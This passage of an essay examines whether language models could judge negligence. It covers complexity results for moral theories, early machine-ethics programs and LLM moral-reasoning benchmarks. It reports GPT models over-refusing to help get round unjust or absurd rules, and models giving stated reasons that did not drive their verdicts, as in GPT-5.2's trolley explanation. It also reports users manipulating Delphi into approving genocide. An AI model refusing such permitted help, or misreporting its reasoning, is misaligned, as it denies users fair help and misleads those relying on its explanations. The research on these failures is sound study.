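Newer models gave a more encouraging result. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight of them list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. The models then saw the same cases again, either with irrelevant details worked in or preceded by an unrelated emotional story or a stranger's chat history. A program scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Depending on the model, lists for the original and altered versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69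 for lists from unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but seem to have left the content of the lists much the same. A much smaller and older model did badly on the same measure, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

The researchers warn that a model could score perfectly by producing the same stock list for every case. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this, since stock lists would make those look alike too. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Kilov and colleagues favoured cases whose wording scored high in a dictionary of moral vocabulary, whereas the harder stories from the year before had their loaded words removed. A word like "betrayed" can help a model find the relevant facts even among many irrelevant details. It is therefore uncertain whether the newer models would do well on those harder stories.

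A good judge must also change the verdict when the facts call for it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They changed the stories by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of the changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

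A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models'. But people's judgments shifted most when strangers became family (12.2 points) and least when the story spelled out the benefits (8.3 points), while most of the models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemma did not necessarily shift as they did when the dilemma changed.

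It is harder to say whether the verdicts moved as they should. Spelling out a benefit that was already there, or adding screams, changes how a reader reacts to the story but not the consequences, so an ideal judge might not change the verdict at all. Turning a stranger into a relative does change the facts, but philosophers disagree about whether that should count, and a court is unlikely to say that a shop must keep its floor drier for the clerk's mother than for anyone else. Sauter and Schirmer measured how closely models' reactions resemble people's, but people's reactions may not be right.

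Stahl's example calls for another kind of change, where the act stays the same but the reason for it varies. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs, such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face, to look for the components inside a model that shift its answer. A model that treats these two lies differently may be responding to the purpose of each lie, or only to the word "innocent". A stricter test would use facts like the bird, which can be stated without moral vocabulary.

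### Which of Stahl's premises survive

The experiments count most against the premise that only someone who shares in human life can select the relevant facts. Language models have had no childhood, yet the eight that Kilov and colleagues tested in 2026 still named much the same features of a case when it was surrounded by irrelevant details. A defender of Stahl could reply that these models do take part in moral discourse, since they learned from human writing and now give personal moral advice to millions of users, but that would abandon his other premise, that computers take no part in it. Either way, his 2004 argument doesn't apply to today's machines in its original form, and his concession about the computers of his day leaves room for that.

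The experiments don't challenge the premise that moral evaluation needs information. They don't challenge the view that meaning comes from shared use either, because they record only the models' outputs. John Searle's famous argument is about whether a system that picks the right facts also understands them, which no list of features can settle. Stahl may also be right that no algorithm fixes the relevant facts in advance, but this matters less than he thought, because nobody gives a language model a list of relevant facts beforehand.

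His point about selection also applies at an earlier stage. In all these experiments, the model started from a written story whose writer had already left out nearly everything. Jurors at a trial also receive an account that has already been narrowed down. Sheppard assumes that even if the reasonable person test were automated, human lawyers would still raise the arguments and human jurors would determine what happened. The machine would then receive the puddle, the customer's report and the fainting as a few lines of text, with irrelevant details such as the price of rice already left out.

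A machine that had to start from the shop's camera footage would come much closer to facing the infinity that Stahl described. It might also have to notice what was missing from the footage. Some evidence suggests that models can do this with written stories. In the 2025 experiment on published stories, assessors judged four of the six models better than lay people at naming further information that would help. But the footage would not show whether a customer had told the clerk about the puddle by phone, and someone would have to think to ask.

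## Weighing the options, and how fast the computation grows

A clerk who has seen the puddle and knows which facts about it matter still has to choose what to do. She can mop at once, put out a cone, close the aisle, fetch a colleague, or do several of these together. The options affect one another. Mopping spreads water over more of the floor, so mopping without a cone may be worse than a cone alone, and a cone is pointless in a closed aisle. So neither she nor a machine that judges her later can score each precaution separately and add up the scores. In the worst case, they have to weigh every combination as a whole.

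Two precautions, each either taken or not, give four possible combinations. Each additional precaution doubles the number, so 30 precautions give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Weighing one combination per second without stopping would take 34 years. This calculation is adapted from one in *On the computational complexity of ethics* by the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2024), a survey of how much computing applying the main moral theories requires. His example is a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each taste good alone but disgusting together.

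### Counting steps

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by counting the steps a method needs to solve it, and they care most about how the count grows with the size of the input. They count steps rather than seconds because a faster computer running the same method finishes sooner but takes the same number of steps. For the shop, the input is the list of precautions.

| Precautions | Pairs of precautions | Combinations | Time for all combinations at a billion a second |
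|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 435 | 1.07 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1,770 | 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |

The number of pairs grows polynomially, which means that it never exceeds some fixed power of the number of precautions (here, the square). The number of combinations grows exponentially, because the number of precautions is itself the exponent. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more precautions in the same time, since ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. (Stenseke's paper and its preprint, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), both print 37 billion years for 60 items at a billion a second, but that is the figure for one a second.)

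A problem is tractable, in the usual technical sense, if some method solves it in a number of steps that is polynomial in the input size, n. A problem is intractable if no known method finds the exact answer in a practical time once the input grows. The distinction is rough, because a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical if n never exceeds five.

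A problem with a huge number of combinations can still be tractable if there is a way to avoid trying them all. Suppose the 30 precautions fall into ten groups of three, and only precautions in the same group affect one another. The clerk can then find the best combination in each group separately, which takes eight checks per group, or 80 in total, instead of about a billion. But if any combination could be surprisingly good or bad, no method can safely skip one, because it might be the best.

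Many practical problems lie somewhere in between. Suppose the shop's manager asks whether some set of precautions costs at most $200 a week and prevents at least nine falls a year, and suppose that this time the costs and benefits simply add up. Anyone can check a proposed set by adding two columns of numbers, but nobody knows a method that finds such a set quickly for every possible list of costs and benefits. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions like this one, for which a proposed "yes" is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The manager's question is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. This conjecture, which remains unproven, is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

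PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. They are the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

An undecidable problem is one that no method solves correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing's example from 1936 is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always got this right. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops otherwise. H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

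### Judging by consequences

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To isolate the work of comparing outcomes, Stenseke first gives the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the value of any act's outcome in a single step. With the oracle, finding the best of n acts takes about n steps, and finding the best plan of at most two acts takes about n². Finding the best plan of any length takes 2ⁿ steps. If the order of the acts also matters, as it does when the clerk mops before or after fetching the cone, the number of steps grows faster than exponentially. Four acts make 15 possible plans if order is irrelevant and 64 if it matters. With ten acts, those numbers rise to 1,023 and nearly ten million.

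Real machines have no oracle and must predict the outcomes themselves. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and carry probabilities. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday and whether the train operators are stressed. A similar network for the spill might include rain, the number of staff on duty, a wet floor, a cone and a fall. Eight yes-or-no variables have only 256 possible combinations of values, which a computer can check almost instantly. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in networks of arbitrary shape is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved three years later that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

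The amount of computation depends heavily on the shape of the network. In a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it, the work grows in proportion to the chain's length. A programmer can therefore speed up the computation by drawing fewer arrows, but may leave out a cause that operates in the real shop.

The clerk at the till also can't see aisle five. She could go and look, but then nobody would be at the till. The standard model of such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent can only assign probabilities to the possible states of the world and updates them after each action and observation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the process has no fixed end, the problem is undecidable.

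Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also studied cases where there are more things to watch than watchers, and the unwatched things keep changing. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. Finding the best way to divide attention in such cases is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and so is finding a policy guaranteed to come close to the best.

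Stenseke suggests that consequentialism may therefore work better as an ideal than as a procedure for making decisions. Many consequentialists would agree, since they hold that the outcome determines which act was right but that people do better in practice by following rules of thumb. Intractability is an objection to the procedure, but it is not an objection to their account of what makes an act right.

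### Judging by duties

In machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral principles into machines, many people assume that following duties takes less computation than weighing consequences. A machine with the rule "if someone reports a spill, put out a cone" only has to look up what to do. Some formal work supports this assumption. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended moral principles from single acts to whole plans and studied how hard it is to judge a plan by each principle. According to Stenseke's summary of this research, the time needed to check a plan against duties grows in proportion to the plan's length, whereas checking it by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete. Checking it against principles of avoiding harm is co-NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but ruling out every counterexample may take an exponential search.

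An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), reached a different ranking. It defined a condition that an act must satisfy under each of three theories and worked out how long a machine would need to check it. Hedonism's condition took the least time to check, while those of consequentialism and deontology, the ethics of duty, fell into equivalent complexity classes. The two rankings needn't conflict, because each applies only to its own paper's formal version of the theories.

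Stenseke thinks the claim that duties require less computation is false in many cases. Looking up a rule is fast only if the machine can already recognise a spill and the rule prescribes the right act every time. He uses the golden rule to show which steps require computation. If a machine treats others as it would like them to treat it, it checks each possible act against each of its own preferences, so 20 acts and ten preferences take 200 checks. A judge who followed this version could never send anyone to prison, since he wouldn't want to go there himself. If the machine considers the preferences of 50 customers instead, it needs 10,000 checks, which is still very few, but now it has to know what 50 people want. In the most demanding version, an agent applies the rule as it would want others to apply it. Stenseke finds that he can't analyse this version without a computational description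 of an adult human.

Duties also depend on what other people do. Customers watch their step less when they trust the shop to keep its floor dry, so how much care the shop should take depends partly on how much care it can expect from them, and vice versa. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, but no fast method is known for finding it in games in general, and the evidence suggests that none exists (the problem is complete for a class called PPAD). Finding the equilibrium with the highest total benefit, the one a moralist would want, is NP-hard and also hard to approximate. When people can follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, another kind of equilibrium is possible. It can be computed in polynomial time, although finding the best one is again usually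 NP-hard.

A programmer might prefer to write the duties down in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission, and let the machine derive what follows. Many versions build on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and treat an act as obligatory if it happens in every acceptable possible world. In several standard systems of modal logic, deciding whether a formula holds in all circumstances is PSPACE-complete. One logic about agents who see to it that something happens has an undecidable fragment. Guido Governatori and colleagues designed a tractable deontic logic, but it can express only very simple statements. It could not express "Staff must warn every customer who might not see the puddle" unless the programmer listed the customers one by one.

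Even with a fast logic, somebody has to give the machine the meaning of words like "careless", which both describe and condemn conduct. Stenseke notes that if such words have exact definitions, as some cognitivists hope, they don't add to the computation the logic requires, but nobody has the definitions. He also considers a more sceptical argument. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). He suggests by analogy that there can never be a decidable moral language as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean.

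I don't see how the analogy can carry that conclusion, and nothing in the theorem requires it.

Rice's theorem is about inspecting arbitrary programs, not about disagreements over definitions. Two shopkeepers who disagree about what counts as "careless" may each use a definition that a computer could apply in a second. They lack an agreed way to choose between the definitions, and more computing time wouldn't give them one.

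Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, similarly argues that, because of the halting problem, machines that infer their moral principles from examples can't reproduce human-like moral reasoning. Turing's proof alone doesn't establish this, because it only rules out a single method that predicts, for every program, whether the program will stop. Many individual programs do stop, and a programmer can make any program stop by setting a time limit, just as juries end their deliberations without first proving that they will.

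### Learning from examples

Virtue ethicists put character before rules and outcomes. They think a good person judges well because experience has given her practical wisdom. Stenseke analyses only the learning, by asking how many examples a machine would need, and doesn't try to compute a whole character.

A standard result in learning theory is that (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ) judged cases are enough, where |H| is the number of rules the machine considers, ε is the error rate its users will tolerate, δ is the risk they accept that the examples are misleading, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that 30 yes-or-no facts describe each spill and that the machine considers only checklists, which require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. There are 3³⁰ such checklists, about 206 trillion. About 750 judged cases are still enough for a 5% error rate and a 1% risk of misleading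 examples, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of checklists.

If the machine instead considers every possible way of sorting the cases into careless and not careless, there are 2 to the power of 1.07 billion rules. The formula then gives about 15 billion examples, roughly 14 times the number of different cases. The saving in examples comes entirely from assuming that carelessness follows a checklist, which a particularist would reject. The related "no free lunch" theorems show more generally that if every pattern of verdicts were equally likely, no learner would do better on new cases than random guessing.

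The formula also assumes that one of the rules under consideration fits all the verdicts and that future cases resemble past ones. But real jurors contradict one another, and finding the weights that agree with as many of their verdicts as possible is NP-hard, so even a machine with plenty of examples may be unable to find the best rule. In practice, large learning systems do much better than this theory suggests, and researchers can't fully explain why. Stenseke concludes that the main problem with moral learning is justifying the assumptions that make it possible, such as which cases count as similar, rather than the amount of computing.

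### How much of this applies to a verdict

From all these results, Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Miles Brundage had argued less formally in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) that the limits of computation, together with the nature of ethics and the complexity of the world, prevent anyone from guaranteeing that a machine will behave ethically. Stenseke's version depends on P ≠ NP and on the assumption that no physical computer is more than polynomially faster than an ordinary one. (The published paper describes this second assumption as false where the argument needs it to be true, evidently a slip.)

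"Perfect" here means giving exact answers to every problem of a given kind, including the hardest. A proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't establish how hard the typical case is. Engineers routinely check chip designs by solving large instances of an NP-complete problem in logic, which works because those instances have structure that a program can exploit. Spills probably have a lot of structure too, since whether the shop plays music doesn't affect whether it needs a cone. Speed matters more for machines that must act at once than for a court, which has months to decide. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) give the examples of self-driving cars avoiding collisions and robots operating on patients in critical care.

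A good approximation may also be enough. If the manager wants the set of precautions that prevents the most falls for $200, and the benefits add up, known methods can find a set within 1% of the best in polynomial time. If the best set would prevent ten falls a year, this one would prevent at least 9.9. But some of the problems above are hard even to approximate. Approximate inference in Bayesian networks becomes tractable if no conditional probability is close to zero, but that condition is hard to meet for accidents, which are rare. Stenseke has a more philosophical reason for concentrating on exact answers, which is that anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough, and the answer may differ from case to case.

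People face the same limits, at least if human thinking is a kind of computation. When people in experiments guess what others will do, their choices fit a model in which they reason about 1.5 levels deep on average, where each level is a further guess about what the other person is thinking. A machine that considers four models of the other person at each of four levels has to solve 4⁴, or 256, PSPACE-complete problems. Thinking less can even lead to better conduct. In a game where two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and cheating, perfectly rational players who know when the last round comes will cheat from the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players can sustain cooperation if their memories are too small to count the rounds.

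Stenseke builds these limits into his Moral Tractability Thesis, under which tractability constrains moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral thought. He allows for problems whose computational demands grow explosively with one part of the input, provided that part stays small, like the groups of three precautions above. As a claim about human minds, the thesis rests on assumptions that he admits are speculative. He also proposes it as a norm: a theory meant to guide people shouldn't require them to solve problems that they can't solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also starts from finite agents and offers a formal framework for analysing the demands that moral problems place on them.

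On either approach, intractability is no reason to think that a machine would be worse than a jury at judging the spill. An objection to machines in particular would have to show that people aren't subject to the same limits, for instance because human judgment isn't computation at all, and complexity theory provides no argument for that.

The reasonable person test lowers the demand further. Jurors only have to decide whether the shop took enough care, not find the best of a billion combinations. In practice the injured customer also has to say what the shop should have done differently. If she says it should have put out a cone, the jurors compare what the shop did with the same conduct plus a cone. Checking a proposed plan is often easy even when finding one may be hard, as with the problems in NP, and at a trial the customer's lawyers do the finding. Proving that no better plan existed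 would be much harder, but the shop doesn't have to, because the customer has the burden of proof and loses if she can't identify a precaution it should have taken. A machine in the jurors' place would benefit from the same division of labour.

But the lawyers may have had two years to think of the cone, while the clerk may have had ten seconds as she looked after someone who had fainted. To judge her fairly, a machine must decide how much thought she owed the customers, and it must apply a different standard to the head office, which had all year to plan the cleaning rota. The verdict therefore depends partly on Stenseke's question of how close is close enough. A complexity theorist can prove that the clerk had no time to compare a billion plans, but can't prove whether she should have considered a few.

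## Programs that evaluate conduct, from written rules to language models

Researchers designed programs to evaluate conduct long before language models could do it. Most of these programs handled only one kind of case, and a person first had to reduce each case to a few numbers or a formula. Later systems accept descriptions in ordinary English, and the newest also give reasons for their verdicts.

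### Rules for a single kind of case

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built a program for cases in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Someone scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again.

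The program learns to rank the duties by looking for a rule that fits cases ethicists have already decided. From four such cases it learned, roughly, that one should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do harm or lose a great deal of good. The scores allowed only 18 different cases of this type, and the rule also gave the answer ethicists favoured in the other 14.

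Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because medicines frighten him. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for avoiding harm and −1 for autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2 and +1. Subtracting the second pair of scores from the first gives 4 for avoiding harm and −2 for autonomy, and the rule requires trying again. If he has thought the matter through, accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy, so the autonomy difference becomes −3 and the rule requires accepting it.

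The Andersons later used the approach for a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal. In their paper on the system, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics and Its Application to Elder Care* (2011), they say that they "constrained the task as much as possible," a passage Sheppard quotes. The system can handle a new drug once a doctor has entered how much harm a missed dose would do and how soon. It couldn't handle the spill unless someone scored the clerk's options on each duty, and whoever did that would already have done most of the judging.

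In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Thomas Powers described a program that would test principles instead of weighing duties. It would apply Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, or maxim. Given a maxim in formal logic, the program would rewrite it to apply to everyone, look for a contradiction, and then label the act forbidden, permitted or obligatory.

Logic alone reveals few contradictions. "Everyone lies" is consistent until someone adds the premise that people stop believing liars. Powers recognised that the machine would need such common knowledge and a way to handle exceptions to it, which makes the computation much harder.

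Carelessness is a hard case for this test. Suppose a shop's maxim is to leave spills until the queue has gone. If every shop did this, many floors would be wet, but that isn't a contradiction. A Kantian would answer that nobody could rationally want such a world, since everyone has to walk through shops. To reach that answer, the machine would need information about what people want and what they would give up for it, which a logical formula doesn't contain.

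Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) is about a self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Leben thinks they would want the worst-off person to do as well as possible, a rule called maximin. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances. With invented figures:

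| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 95% | 20% | 90% | 20% | 2.05 |
| Swerve | 40% | 70% | 75% | 40% | 1.85 |

The car swerves, because 40% is better than 20%, although braking would save slightly more people on average.

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Geoff Keeling disputes Leben's interpretation of Rawls's thought experiment and argues that maximin gives the worst-off person too much weight. In a more extreme case, braking leaves one person with a 40% chance of survival and ten others with 99%, while swerving leaves all eleven with 41%. Maximin requires the car to swerve, which improves one person's chance by one percentage point but raises expected deaths from 0.7 to about 6.5.

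Someone who thought she was equally likely to be any of the eleven would put her chance of surviving at 94% if the car braked and 41% if it swerved, so she would hardly choose swerving. Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic institutions of a society, where he thought people had no grounds for assigning probabilities, but Leben's car has probabilities to use.

Sheppard acknowledges that handwritten systems like these need hardly any data, but he thinks they work only in narrow situations, partly because people disagree widely about morality. Jurors apply the same negligence test to a spill, a lawnmower and a crane, and each activity involves facts and options that a program for medicine reminders was not written to handle. Sheppard thinks applying the test might require something closer to a "multi-purpose moral deliberator".

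Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, doubts that rules would work even for negligence alone. In an online discussion of Colin Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, he wrote that negligence has no general criteria, though people who understand the concept can recognise it case by case. He thought engineers should stop trying to make machines follow moral principles and instead try to make them respond to each situation as a wise person would. He suggested that neural networks might learn to do this from past cases under guidance, as children do. Engineers could perhaps then copy the skill from one machine to another, whereas each person has to learn it afresh.

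### Learning from rewards and from verdicts

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Allen and Wendell Wallach distinguish top-down from bottom-up design. A top-down designer starts with an ethical theory and writes a program to apply it, as Powers and Leben did. A bottom-up designer lets the machine acquire its standards through examples or simulated evolution. The Andersons combined the two by choosing the duties themselves and letting the program learn how to rank them. Wallach and Allen liked the idea of growing virtues in a neural network, but thought the networks of 2009 were far from capable of anything like moral development.

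Reinforcement learning is a bottom-up method in which a machine tries out actions, receives a number as a reward for each, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a 2020 proposal, recommends using the principles of reinforcement learning to study how people make moral choices, then designing artificial agents from the results. It illustrates this with a small simulated world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

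Suppose a sale brings such an agent 10 coins if it deals honestly and 14 if it cheats. If the designer deducts 3 for cheating, cheating is still worth 11, and the agent learns to cheat. If she deducts 5, cheating is worth 9, and it learns to be honest. The size of the deduction determines what the agent does, much as the price put on pain determined the result under the Hand formula. If the designer took the figure from human psychology, the agent would make the same trade-off people make, which may not be the one they ought to make.

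Sheppard sees promise in a variant called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes conduct and infers the values behind it. He says it would need a large amount of data on human moral decisions. A machine that learned this way by watching shops would also learn from the careless ones.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model they had trained further on 1.7 million moral judgments that people had made about everyday situations. Given a user's description of an act, Delphi returned a short verdict, such as that the act was rude. It distinguished helping a friend, which is good, from helping a friend spread fake news, which is not. In that first report, human assessors agreed with up to 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model without the extra training.

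Delphi covered far more kinds of conduct than any of the handwritten systems, but users of the public version soon found ways to mislead it. It approved of genocide, for example, if the user added that it would make everybody happy. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research by Fraser and colleagues suggesting that Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy before community.

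The 92.1% figure is evidence about whether a machine's verdicts match people's. Delphi gave verdicts without arguments, so nobody could assess its reasoning from its output.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict

Language models can argue for their verdicts at length, but most tests have not assessed those arguments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts* for focusing on whether models match human judgments.

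Julia Haas and colleagues make a similar complaint in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the considerations that matter. A model that has absorbed the published dilemmas and the commentary on them may perform well without being competent. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests to include cases that models have not seen, such as a strange family relationship created by artificial insemination, and to vary relevant and irrelevant facts systematically. Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

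Kilov and colleagues assessed reasoning by having people compare answers to their 24 stories, but this is too laborious for thousands of cases. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, instead uses checklists to assess reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In some of them a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others the machine itself must act, as with the research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. Another expert then reviewed each list.

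Suppose the list for the spill had only three criteria: mentioning that a customer had reported the puddle (+3), weighing the puddle against the needs of the person who had fainted (+2), and advising the shop to delete its camera footage (−3). An answer that mentions the report, omits the person who had fainted and does not advise deleting the footage earns six of the eight available points, or 75%.

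A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks the answers. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts and found reasonable agreement, with a score of 76 out of 100 on the group of answers where it did worst. They also checked whether the lists favoured one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote careful arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

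The main results concern the models' thinking traces, the text a model produces before its final answer. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each of four models satisfied, and the average for all 14. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | Identifies considerations | Reasons clearly | Weighs considerations logically | Helps the user decide | Avoids harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
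| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 63.1 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of 14 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

On average, the models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at explaining how competing considerations affect one another. The paper's text gives lower averages for these two, 77.5% and 41.5%, than its table does. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in the coming tournament.

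The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families, and the scores had almost no correlation with results in mathematics or programming. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models write out more of their steps, which gives the marker more to credit. After they corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. Comparisons between companies are also uncertain, because developers of closed models tend to release only summaries of the thinking traces. Gemini may have scored low partly because the marker received less of its reasoning.

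In a companion test of 150 cases, the models were told which ethical theory to use. They averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics. A court that adopted the moral conception of reasonableness would therefore get better reasoning from these models under some versions of that conception than under others.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses the benchmark and attributes the low scores partly to the wording and coverage of the experts' criteria. Lazar, one of the researchers behind the paper, puts the best models' original scores at about 60–70% in his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* and objects that nobody knows what such a figure means without a human score for comparison. When his group had models write the criteria, scores under the same scoring method rose as high as 89%. Scores also improved significantly when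 the researchers removed ambiguities from the experts' criteria.

The improvement on the experts' own lists is the better evidence, because criteria written by a model may reward whatever language models habitually say, while the tidied lists presumably still contain what the philosophers thought important. The experts' essays in *MoReBench* also partly support Lazar. If careful human reasoning scored only 0.53, even at 500 words, a middling score for a model isn't obviously a failure.

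Lazar then calls competence with single written cases "either solved or solvable". That is a generous assessment of a question on which his own group has done much of the work. The reanalysis claims less, limiting its conclusion to structured dilemmas and warning that a model may still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

Lazar reports weaker results on coherence across cases, which a judge needs to treat like cases alike. His group used ladders of seven statements, in which each statement has more of the same good or bad feature than the one before. A ladder for shops might run from a puddle left for two minutes to one left for two hours. A model that rates each step as worse than the last should choose it less often over a fixed alternative, such as a shop that blocks its fire exit. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this kind of coherence,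 and a model trained only to continue text scored 10%.

The group also tested whether models can tell when a rule should be obeyed. GPT models refused to help users get round rules at nearly the same high rate whether the refusal was justified or the rule was unjust or absurd. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between these cases. Lazar blames the companies' training rather than a lack of ability. Deferring to rules in this way would be a handicap in negligence cases, where a driver can keep to the speed limit and still be careless.

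### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model can give an excellent argument that played no part in reaching its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) looked for such mismatches using the stages of moral reasoning associated with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, as a person might appeal to human dignity to defend a choice that keeps her out of trouble.

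The reasons a model gives can also depend on whether it gives them before or after its answer. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an unsigned literature summary, describes an experiment in which Samway and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. Reasoning written before the answer referred more to duties, while explanations written afterwards referred more to consequences. It is hard to see why the explanations would differ from the earlier reasoning in this way if they simply described what had decided the answer.

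A model's reasoning before it answers isn't necessarily a reliable guide to the quality of its answer either. *MoReBench* found that, after correcting for length, models with better thinking traces tended to give better final answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.47) and, with so few models, not statistically significant.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to measure how much an explanation reveals. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. If the explanation reveals what the answer depended on, the prediction should improve. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

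(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 20%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They were also more useful than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers infer that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack. But only one of the seven sets of questions was about moral dilemmas. In the others, the models predicted things like heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave.

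Depending on the model, roughly 5–15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, for example, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Swerving violated the principle it had stated, and only the sex of the victims had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

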